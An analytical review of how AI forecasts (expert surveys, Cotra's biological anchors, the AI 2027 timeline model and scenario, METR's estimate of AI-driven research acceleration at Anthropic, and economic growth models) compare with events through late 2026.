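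The researchers' answers have also been unstable. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart reported that the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 survey. Forecasts that change this much in a year reflect recent news as much as they predict the future. Sarma and colleagues worry that such surveys may attract researchers who are unusually optimistic about their field. If so, the researchers who didn't take part would have been even further off on mathematics.

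### Errors on capability, money, work and opinion

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress the most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what company leaders promise within six months arrives in six to 18 months. Grading his own formal forecasts, he finds two clear misses, both of which predicted much slower progress than occurred.

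His ranking needs careful interpretation, because nearly all of the capability questions depended on whether the faster AI progress that began in 2024 would last. Todd often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. When progress is fast, ranking people by accuracy gives much the same order as ranking them by how much progress they expected. If AI had fallen short of expectations, as green hydrogen did, the superforecasters would probably have ranked highest and the company leaders lowest.

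The size and direction of the errors differ by subject. The forecasts below come from Todd's comparison, except for the AI Digest result on public opinion. The first concerns METR's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI completes four times out of five, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Time horizon (METR) of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
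| Revenue | $90 billion annualised for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Adoption | AI assists 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Employment and GDP | No large effects yet | No large effects by October 2026 |
| Public opinion | 2% of Americans name technology as the top problem by the end of 2025 | 0.6% |

Forecasters underestimated AI capability, revenue and adoption, were about right on jobs and output, and overestimated public concern. Even *AI 2027*, an unusually aggressive scenario, underestimated the leading company's revenue. Applying the same correction to every forecast, such as expecting everything to happen sooner, would therefore have improved some and made others worse.

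The employment result is the weakest evidence in the table. "Large" has no agreed threshold, and economies rarely change much in 18 months, so predicting no large effects was safe. A forecast that AI would assist 4% of work tasks is a better test because its error can be measured.

The self-graded predictions in the State of AI Report cover a longer period. With half credit for partial successes, they scored 75% on the AI industry's products and behaviour, 63% on research, 44% on hardware, and 38% on both investment and geopolitics. The report's writers conclude that they predict technologists better than dealmakers and governments. The part about governments is doubtful, since their policy predictions scored 67%, and some of these categories contain only four predictions. More usefully, they explain that they often had the direction right but the date wrong, and sometimes picked the right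 trend but the wrong company.

A forecaster who picks the wrong company as the leader in a one-year prediction loses a single point. In a detailed forecast, the same mistake can make more of the forecast wrong, because later claims about who holds power, which government can regulate the leader and whose shares rise may all depend on which company is ahead.

### From a good year to a transformed society

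The AI Digest survey comes close to directly testing a chained forecast. Its respondents were roughly right about the first step, AI systems' benchmark performance a year ahead, but wrong by a factor of about two on revenue and three on public concern, in opposite directions. Their accuracy about the technology did not extend to its consequences, even though errors had little time to compound. One survey with two social questions can't establish a general rule, but Arb's grading of predictions by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein found a similar gap in accuracy between technology and its effects over decades.

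A good short-run record is also weak evidence about a dramatic claim that has yet to be resolved. Suppose one forecaster gives mass unemployment a 3% chance of starting in any given year and another gives it 20%. After three years without it, the evidence favours the first by only 1.8 to 1 (0.97³ divided by 0.8³). A reader who began undecided between them should now be about 64% confident in the first. If the second forecaster expects mass unemployment to start only after AI can do most office work without supervision, and it still can't, those three years are even weaker evidence.

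Some questions from the 2022 tournament will test broader claims when they resolve in 2030. They include what share of people in rich countries will be working or looking for work, and what share of American output will come from software and information services. Another is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

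## AI timeline models built from chained estimates, compared with events

A timeline model calculates a date for human-level AI from several estimates, such as how much computing power the AI will need and how quickly that power is getting cheaper. Members of a forecasting panel, by contrast, can give a date without explaining how they reached it. Nobody can check a model's date until it passes, but events can show within a few years which of its estimates were wrong.

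### Biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, released a draft report containing the most influential timeline model of the early 2020s. She estimated how much computation training a human-level AI would take with 2020 methods, how quickly better algorithms would reduce that amount, how quickly computation would get cheaper, and how much a company would spend on training. In her model, human-level AI becomes possible in the first year a company can afford the required computation.

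Since nobody knew the true requirement, Cotra averaged several guesses from biology, which she called "anchors". Some started from the computing power of a human brain and varied with how far ahead the AI would have to plan, from seconds to years. Another counted the computation done by all animal brains throughout evolution, nearly all of it in tiny worms. The resulting median date was in the early 2050s.

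Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, compares the inputs to Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors model with later events. It relies on a 2025 analysis by John Crox, who used data from Epoch AI.

| Input | Cotra's estimate | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on computation | Close | |
| Price of computation | Close | |
| Length of training runs | Left out | Runs grew longer |
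| Algorithmic progress | About 30% a year | About 200% a year |
| All inputs combined | 3.6-fold growth a year | 10.7-fold growth a year |

The last row shows growth in "effective compute", the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. All the errors made progress look too slow, so they did not cancel out. On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7.

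A simplified calculation shows the effect on the date. Suppose effective compute has to grow by a factor of a trillion, roughly the distance Astral Codex Ten describes. That takes 22 years at 3.6-fold growth and 12 years at 10.7-fold growth. Correcting algorithmic progress alone brings it down to 13. (Cotra's own date was later than this suggests because she expected growth in spending to slow.)

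Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one paper, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, about image recognition. They found that matching a well-known 2012 program took 44 times less computation by 2019, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. Cotra thought progress would be slower on a broad task than on a narrow benchmark that researchers could directly optimise, so she lowered the rate. Later researchers found that efficiency had improved much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, so her adjustment, though reasonable, went in the wrong direction. She had warned readers that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

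The anchors, which critics had attacked most, contributed much less to the error. Astral Codex Ten reports that the highest and lowest anchors cancelled out, and that keeping only the most plausible anchor would hardly have changed the result. This may have been luck. If an average is accurate only because one guess was far too high and another far too low, that is no reason to trust the next average made the same way.

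Some critics did identify the real problem. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that a model could look complicated but depend on one or two inputs, giving the price of computation as an example and also mentioning algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, complained that Cotra had used fixed values for some inputs instead of ranges. This made the model overconfident. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

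In a prize-winning review, Jennifer Lin questioned whether the AI architectures of 2022 could scale up to human-level AI, and whether anyone knew how to search for one that could. Scaling has since worked better than her review suggested it would, but the doubt won't be fully settled until someone builds human-level AI.

Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defended the model as a way to set limits on the date. It has held up well as a limit on how late AI is likely to arrive, since faster algorithms only bring the date forward, but it looks poor as a limit on how early. When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model (Davidson was Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy), the date moved from 2043 to 2030. That calculation used data from the years in question, so it shows which input mattered but doesn't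 count as a successful forecast.

### The curve behind *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* came with its own timeline model. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the scenario's authors, the host describes *AI 2027* as a story with numerical forecasts in its appendices. One of those forecasts extended the trend in time horizon (METR) until AI could complete tasks long enough for it to replace the best human programmers.

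This calculation needs the current time horizon (METR), the required time horizon, the time each doubling takes, and the shape of the curve. On an exponential curve, every doubling takes the same amount of time. *AI 2027* also gave a lot of weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The table uses an assumed first doubling time of 4.5 months.

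| Doublings needed | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 20 | 90 months | 40 months |
| Infinitely many | Never | 45 months |

Ten extra doublings correspond to tasks about a thousand times as long. They delay the forecast date by almost four years on the exponential curve but by less than one year on the superexponential curve. Choosing the superexponential curve therefore nearly determines the date, regardless of what AI systems can do today or how long the required tasks are.

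In June 2025 the pseudonymous writer titotal made this a central point of a long critique of the model. He argued that the authors had little evidence for that particular curve, and that several very different curves fitted METR's few data points. He also found that the model had not produced the curve in a widely shared graph, which seemed to show the model's curve running through METR's data.

Lifland accepted several of the technical criticisms and revised the model. He and his co-authors agreed that the graph did not show the model's output, but they defended the superexponential curve. An AI that can do tasks of any length a human can do has, in effect, an infinite time horizon (METR), which an exponential curve never reaches. They also thought that going from one-year tasks to two-year tasks might require fewer new skills than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks.

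That is a decent argument for *some* upward bend, but it doesn't establish when the bend starts or how sharp it is. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the doubling time fell from about 7 months to 3.5. That fall is consistent with a superexponential curve, but also with a single jump in 2024 from one steady rate to a faster one.

The published graph later made the model harder to grade. When the AI Futures Project compared METR's measurements with its forecasts, it found that the trend had moved at 1.04 times the speed of a central trajectory from the model, but only 0.66 times the speed of the graph. Progress was therefore either almost exactly on schedule or about a third slower than forecast, depending on which curve counts as the forecast. A reader who had seen only the graph would have good reason to use the second figure.

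The model's median date for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but Lifland set his own at 2030 to allow for things the model might have missed. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), he judged that 2030 looked more accurate.

### Dates that moved later, then earlier

At the end of 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced this model with the more elaborate AI Futures Model. Its dates were later, mainly because the project assumed that AI would speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated. The new model centres on an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland's and Daniel Kokotajlo's median dates then changed twice in eight months.

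| Published | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains the April change. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 because new AI systems had continued the fast trend. He also reduced the METR time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

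Suppose AI systems can do one-hour tasks and need to do tasks that take a working year, or about 2,000 hours. That requires 11 doublings, so the shorter doubling time brings the date forward by about 16 months. Lowering the requirement from three years to one brings it forward another six months. The change in doubling time came from measurements, but the change in the requirement came from one person's impression of a system whose measured performance had already affected the doubling time. Revising an estimate in response to an impression is not wrong, but it makes the forecast depend more on its author's mood than a reader would expect from the equations.

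In August the group added a method based on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. An uplift of 1 means no help, so in the model the extra speed (uplift minus 1) doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The extra speed must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

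The forecast date depends more on his starting point than on his finishing point. Raising the required uplift to 32, the full model's median, delays it by only about four months. But for the starting uplift, Lifland and colleagues cite a METR study that found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low, and a survey of Anthropic's staff that gave 4. Starting from 1.04 moves the date to about April 2030, while starting from 4, with the 3.5-month doubling time that the surveys suggest, moves it to about May 2027.

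A third method extrapolated AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave similar dates, which he said made him somewhat more confident. He had chosen the inputs to all three, however, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The group acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views, though its members had mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing inputs.

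The medians also don't show how uncertain the forecasters were. In August, Lifland gave an 80% chance that the automated coder would arrive between June 2027 and October 2070. Brendan Halstead's range ran from January 2027 to January 2050, and Kokotajlo's from January 2027 to April 2030. A two-year shift is small compared with Lifland's range but large compared with Kokotajlo's.

### METR's report on Anthropic

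All of these forecasts depended on how much AI was already speeding up AI research. Outsiders had little evidence about that until November 2026, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies for such work, though the companies give it free use of their models.

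METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but said it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

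METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for that share of the increase, then AI alone makes progress about 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast, depending on how one divides the increase between AI and other causes. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% under even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's.

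They were not the only ones caught out. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

After METR's report, the AI Futures forecasters all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. By then, a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Several simple extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Another forecast used only the August model's simulations in which the speed-up had reached 1.7 by November,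 and its median was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May made that date later, because it implied slower growth in the speed-up.

Keeping only the futures that match a measurement makes sense if the measurement is reliable, but METR's was not very precise. Suppose a forecaster gives a large speed-up a 4% chance, then reads a report that is ten times as likely to appear if the speed-up is real as if it is not. The forecaster should raise the chance to 29%, which is still far from certain. The group had a reason to change its estimate by more than this, since such a surprise also suggests that the model behind the 4% was faulty.

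Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault by changing the model's inputs and structure, but called this work highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. One possible cause is that in 2025 they lowered their estimate of the speed-up from AI before full automation, which made their forecast dates later. METR's report is evidence that they lowered it too much.

### How much faster are the researchers?

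*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) examines what a doubling would require. Cotra worked at METR by then but had no part in the report. Her argument has three steps.

AI progress comes from both better algorithms and larger training runs. If algorithms normally provide 60% of progress and the rest does not speed up, algorithms must improve 2.7 times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra's own range was about 2 to 3. Better algorithms depend on both researchers' labour and the computing power to test their ideas. If the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Fast progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the required labour speedup today to about 10 times. Anthropic's staff had reported an uplift of about 12 in informal polls, which seemed to agree with this estimate.

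The economics writer Karthik Tadepalli had used a similar calculation to support METR's findings, but then changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli 2026), he calculated that if AI made every researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models, and he doubted that its staff would agree.

OpenAI had asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep using the latest AI instead of an older model. Tadepalli's figures fit a rule in which a team must grow fourfold to work twice as fast. Under that rule, keeping 2% of the staff corresponds to a speed-up of √50, or about 7, while keeping 60%, the median researcher's answer, corresponds to about 1.3. By his calculation, an uplift of 1.3 would speed up overall progress by only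 10% to 12%.

He thought faster growth in the computing power researchers use to test ideas could explain much of the rest. METR had ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the cause, but not this. If computing power for experiments had grown at twice its usual rate, that alone would make progress 1.24 times as fast. Multiplying this by 1.12 gives about 1.4, well short of Anthropic's doubling, though it happens to equal METR's estimate for all companies' models together.

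The comparison with OpenAI assumes the two companies get similar help from AI, but Anthropic may be ahead. There is also some evidence for an uplift well above 1.3. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old, he calculated that coding agents alone must have made researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagreed with him. An uplift between 2 and 7 seems more likely than either the survey's 1.3 or the polls' 12. Nobody outside the company can check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

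Anthropic's progress could also have accelerated without AI speeding up research much. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's progress had also doubled in speed around the time it introduced reasoning models in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, perhaps because it was getting the benefit of the same training method a year later. This would explain why METR found a smaller acceleration across all companies. If this explanation is right, Anthropic's progress should now continue at a steady rate, whereas Lifland and colleagues expect it to keep accelerating. Another year of scores should help show which is right.

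Tadepalli's other main objection is that even if AI systems take over AI research in 2027, they may still need data from medicine, law or management before they can match the best people in those fields, and collecting it could be slow. The forecast that all white-collar work could be automated before 2028 depends completely on this later step from AI research to other fields. METR studied only AI research, so its report provides no evidence about that step.

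### Long tasks in tests and at work

The technology writer Ramez Naam questioned the measurements. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts based on METR's time horizon with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about AI's performance on their own research work. An extrapolation for September 2026 implied that the best AI could complete 26.7-hour tasks four times out of five. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes. Naam also found that the gap was growing.

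Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, by contrast, estimates that the length of task AI can complete is only two or three times shorter on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies than on METR's tests, and finds no sign that this gap is growing rapidly. For programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check, it estimates a length about 20 times longer than on METR's tests, whereas the author had expected a factor of four.

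Much of the conflict may come from the different success rates the estimates require. Redwood's estimate is for AI succeeding half the time, while Naam's is for 80%. Suppose 15% of real tasks fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as vague instructions or missing access to a file. To reach 80% overall, the AI has to succeed on 94% of the other tasks, which it can do only if they are very short. To reach 50%, it needs to succeed on only 59% of them. A few impossible tasks can greatly reduce the task length an AI can handle at 80% success while barely affecting the length it can handle at 50%. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections he had received.

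Naam's evidence still counts against reading "one-month tasks in 2027" off the METR trend and concluding that AI will do a typical employee's monthly project unsupervised. It is weaker evidence against the claim that AI research is accelerating, because a company can give its AI systems the long tasks that are easy to check and leave the messy ones to people. Naam used almost no data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures.

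These arguments took place on blogs, within weeks of the forecasts, and in 2025 one pseudonymous blogger did a good part of the work of checking the *AI 2027* model. Sarma and colleagues recommend a more formal process, in which independent institutions test influential AI forecasting models as rigorously as others test climate models, and compare their predictions with outcomes as evidence arrives.

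### Two models of the whole economy

Models of AI's effect on the economy disagree even more than models of its arrival. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel-winning economist at MIT, multiplied three estimates to predict how much AI would raise US productivity over ten years. He estimated that about 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic value, were exposed to AI, and that businesses would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within the decade (4.6% of all tasks). He also estimated that AI would cut the total cost of those tasks by about 14%. Together, these give a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu thought even this was probably too high, because the early evidence on savings came from easy tasks.

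In GATE, which Ege Erdil and colleagues published at Epoch AI in 2025, the share of tasks done by AI rises as investment buys more computing power and better algorithms. This automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more investment. With enough automation, the loop produces growth far faster than any country has ever had, because the economy can add AI workers as quickly as it can build chips.

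The main disagreement is about how many tasks AI will take over. Raising Acemoglu's share of tasks from 4.6% to 50%, with the same cost savings, would still give a gain of only about 7% over a decade, so a larger share is not enough for explosive growth. But GATE's reinvestment loop can continue only if AI keeps taking over new tasks. If AI stalled at 5% of tasks, there would be little extra output to reinvest. Acemoglu's formula is suited to small changes and has no such loop, so his estimate is low partly because of what he chose to leave out.

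His estimate of 4.6% by the mid-2030s already looks too low. AI was assisting with 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, according to the figures in Todd's comparison of forecasts with events. The two numbers aren't quite comparable, because his counts tasks AI does more cheaply rather than tasks it helps with. His figure for cost savings is harder to check, and his conclusion can't be tested yet. A gain of 0.07% a year would be too small to see in national statistics, so the absence of large effects on output by October 2026 fits his estimate. It also fits GATE, in which explosive growth comes only after AI has automated much more of the economy.

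GATE is also hard to grade because users can set its inputs, and because it calculates what an ideal planner would invest, while real companies may invest differently. Greenblatt reviewed it for Epoch AI and disagreed substantially with its modelling choices and emphasis. He thought the disagreement might come from different views about the facts. He considered Davidson's earlier model, the successor to biological anchors, much better for readers who already follow AI forecasting.

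## AI scenarios compared with events

A scenario makes claims about every year it covers, so graders can start comparing it with events almost at once, whereas they can check only a timeline model's inputs until its predicted date passes. Three influential AI scenarios are now old enough to grade: Daniel Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like" (2021), Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) and *AI 2027* (2025). They predicted AI capabilities and investment well, but were less accurate about competitors, governments and the public. The dates for their most dramatic events have not yet arrived.

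### A blog post from 2021

Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like" more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He guessed what the next year would bring, treated that guess as if it had happened, and then guessed the year after. He told Asterisk in the interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* that each year was his best guess at a plausible continuation, but that he had not been confident everything in the story would happen. He did not put a probability on each claim, so a grader can only count how many came true.

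*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) gives such a count for 35 predictions about 2022 to 2024.

| Year | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

Of the 35 predictions in these rows, 19 (54%) were correct. Giving half credit for those in the middle column raises the score to 67%. The evaluation's own totals leave out two of the predictions. The share that was fully correct fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. With so few predictions, a fall that large would happen by luck alone about one time in nine, but it fits the usual pattern of forecasts being less accurate the further ahead they look.

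The grader says in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* that the grading took about an hour, or less than two minutes per prediction, and relied mostly on intuition. Some scores changed after Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's co-author on *AI 2027*, saw them, though he didn't check them all. Some of the post's claims would take much longer to check. For example, one passage describes a recommendation algorithm that is rewarded in training for making users less likely to write, within the next 48 hours, something that deserves censorship. Nobody outside a social media company could easily find out whether that had happened.

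Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the technical claims in Kokotajlo's post held up, while most of the political, geopolitical and cultural ones didn't. Kokotajlo correctly expected language models to write notes to themselves while working on a problem, and AI companies to earn enough by 2023 to pay for training runs costing over $100 million. He was also roughly right about the size of the largest training run in 2024.

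*Introducing AI 2027* lists three misses in Kokotajlo's predictions. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025. Both happened in late 2022, so a strict grader would mark the predictions wrong even though he foresaw the events. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which did not appear. Language models could write persuasive propaganda by then, as he expected, but people did not use them the way he predicted.

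### *Situational Awareness*

In June 2024, Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page argument rather than a story. He expected larger amounts of computing power and better algorithms each to increase AI's effective computing power about threefold a year, or about tenfold combined. From this he concluded that AI models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He also forecast trillion-dollar computing clusters, an arms race between the United States and China, a government project to build advanced AI, and superintelligence.

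Leopold Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", which is hard to grade because one reader might take it to mean 20% and another 60%. If 2027 ends without AGI, he can fairly reply that he never said it was certain.

For *How did Leo do* (2026), Jamie Harris had the AI model Claude compare the essay's main claims with evidence up to March 2026, followed by two rounds of error-checking. The first version included little about the race between the United States and China, which is central to the essay. The choice of which claims to check can change an evaluation's result as much as lenient grading can. A reader pointed out that the Chinese government was discouraging or delaying imports of Nvidia's H200 chips, apparently to help the Chinese chipmaker Huawei. A government racing to build human-level AI as fast as possible would presumably want those chips. Harris agreed that the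 evaluation had underemphasised the race and added a section on it.

An independent scorecard from mid-2026 covers eight of the essay's claims. Its keeper, who also used Claude, judged three to be on track and one wrong. The other four had not reached their dates. The three on track are that AI would outperform college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026, that effective computing power would keep growing at the stated rate, and that investment would accelerate enormously. All three concern the inputs to Aschenbrenner's argument or its early steps. The four undecided claims include the ones people read the essay for: AI that can replace AI researchers, the government project and superintelligence.

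The claim marked wrong was Aschenbrenner's prediction that open models, which anyone can download, would fade as the leading companies kept their best methods secret. By mid-2026 the best open models from China were only about three to six months behind. A reader thought this was a miss, but not a clear one, since open models were still well behind and investors clearly believed that the leading companies had an advantage. Aschenbrenner was right if the claim is read narrowly, to mean that the very best models would stay private. But his advice that governments treat AI companies' secrets as a matter of national security is much less compelling if a rival can download something nearly as good a few months later.

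Assessments of a forecast can become outdated within months. Aschenbrenner had sketched annualised AI revenue of about $100 billion, which looked clearly too optimistic in March 2026, when the highest estimate was about $60 billion. By July, according to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached a combined $100 billion, so the figure no longer looked too high, at least if it was meant for the whole industry.

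### The pace multiplier

*AI 2027* used the same method as Kokotajlo's 2021 post but took far more work. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario one period at a time, beginning with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started again. They also held about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out how events might unfold, and received comments from more than 100 people.

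The resulting scenario has enough dates and numbers for its authors to grade it with a pace multiplier, which is the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the scenario. A multiplier of 1 means progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is half as fast as in the scenario.

OpenAI's valuation is a simple example. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out in early April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June, two to three months later. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after about six months. Dividing the predicted wait by the actual one gives a multiplier between a third and a half, depending on which day in June the grader chooses. Under a hit-or-miss rule, the prediction would have failed.

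The multiplier penalizes a delay of a given length more when the milestone was due sooner after publication. If another milestone was due 20 months after publication and also arrived four months late, its multiplier would be 20 divided by 24, or 0.83. A scenario that is always four months behind will therefore score better every year, even though its delay has not shrunk.

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project put progress in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The figure depends on how the predictions are weighted, because seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. For example, if those seven averaged 95% of the scenario's pace and the other eight averaged 57.5%, the average over all 15 would be 75%. If computing power were instead one of five equally weighted categories, and the other four averaged 57.5%, the result would be 65%. The group preferred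 to weight by category because it was more uncertain about what AI could do with a given amount of computing power than about the amount itself.

The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that benchmarks and data centres were raising the average, while uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, was far behind. Uplift matters because the plot of *AI 2027* depends on AI speeding up AI research. One author replied that the low grade for uplift mostly reflected a revised estimate of its level, not slow growth.

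The AI Futures Project wrote its scenario before METR published a trial in which open-source developers took *longer* to finish tasks when they could use AI tools. The project later decided that it had overestimated uplift (the speedup from using AI) in early 2025, and that uplift had only reached the assumed starting level by the end of the year. Uplift was well below the level in the scenario, but because the starting estimate was too high, the scenario's grade on uplift is weak evidence of how fast uplift was growing.

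### Grades that rose during 2026

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate from about 65% to about 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70% to 90%. By then they had removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including one of the worst misses, the prediction that AI would score 85% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified. The best score was 72% at the time of the scenario and only 74.5% by mid-2025. But they had also removed the computing predictions for late 2025, most of which had done well. Dropping old predictions makes sense for measuring the current pace, but the August grade can't be compared directly with the one from February.

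Small differences in the grade change the forecast date. Kokotajlo estimates that the automated coder (AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers) would arrive in mid-2027 if progress ran at 75% of the predicted pace, and in early 2028 if it ran at 60%.

In November, METR published its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated that if METR was right, this speed-up was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In nine months, AI's contribution to research had gone from the scenario's weakest area to one where events seemed to be moving faster than it predicted. Some of that change was real, but some of it reflects how poorly anyone can measure the research speed-up, which the scenario depends on most.

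Outsiders have graded *AI 2027* too. One independent tracker follows 53 of its predictions. AI agents collect the evidence, and a person approves every change.

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead of schedule | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind schedule | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The first three rows contain 27 predictions, or 51% of the total. Excluding predictions that nobody can test yet raises this share to 61%, and also excluding the "emerging" ones raises it to 87%. The 51% is a share of predictions and the 75% is an average pace, so both can be correct. For example, if half of a scenario's predictions came true on time and the other half moved at half speed, 50% would be on track and the average pace would be 75%.

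The tracker's keeper noticed that predictions about danger and security were coming true earlier than those about capability. For example, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. *AI 2027* did not depict this ability until early 2027, in a fictional model called Agent-2. But finding software flaws is itself a capability, so it would be more accurate to say that AI became good at hacking sooner than the scenario depicted, and good at some other things later.

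*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) judged the forecast more generously than the AI Futures Project later did. It counted a score of 82% on SWE-bench Verified in late September 2025 as only a month late and "remarkably close" to the predicted 85%. It credited an August model, Claude Opus 4.1, with 80%, while the AI Futures Project gave the same model 74.5%. The higher scores probably came from letting the model make several attempts at each problem. Even on the higher figures, the score was three points short and a month late, which is a long delay for a forecast made less than six months ahead.

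### The most likely date and the expected date

Real progress in 2025 and 2026, at 65% or 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, was slower than the story but faster than Lifland's median forecast implied. The story used its authors' most likely year, and their median dates were later. In the story, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. The accompanying timeline model gave a median of December 2028, 44 months after publication, and Lifland's own median was 2030, or roughly 63 months. If progress ran at a constant fraction of the story's pace, those medians would correspond to about 50% and 40% of that pace.

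Critics who graded the scenario as if it were the authors' median forecast made an understandable mistake. The scenario's title is a year, and the note explaining the difference appeared more than seven months later.

Writing a story one step at a time can also make it too fast. Suppose a development has four stages, each with a 50% chance of taking six months, a 30% chance of taking a year and a 20% chance of taking two years. A writer who always chooses the most likely next step will give every stage six months, so the story ends after two years. But the most likely total is four years, and there is a 94% chance that it will be more than two. A stage can run late by much more than it can finish early, and a story made of typical steps leaves out the one or two long delays.

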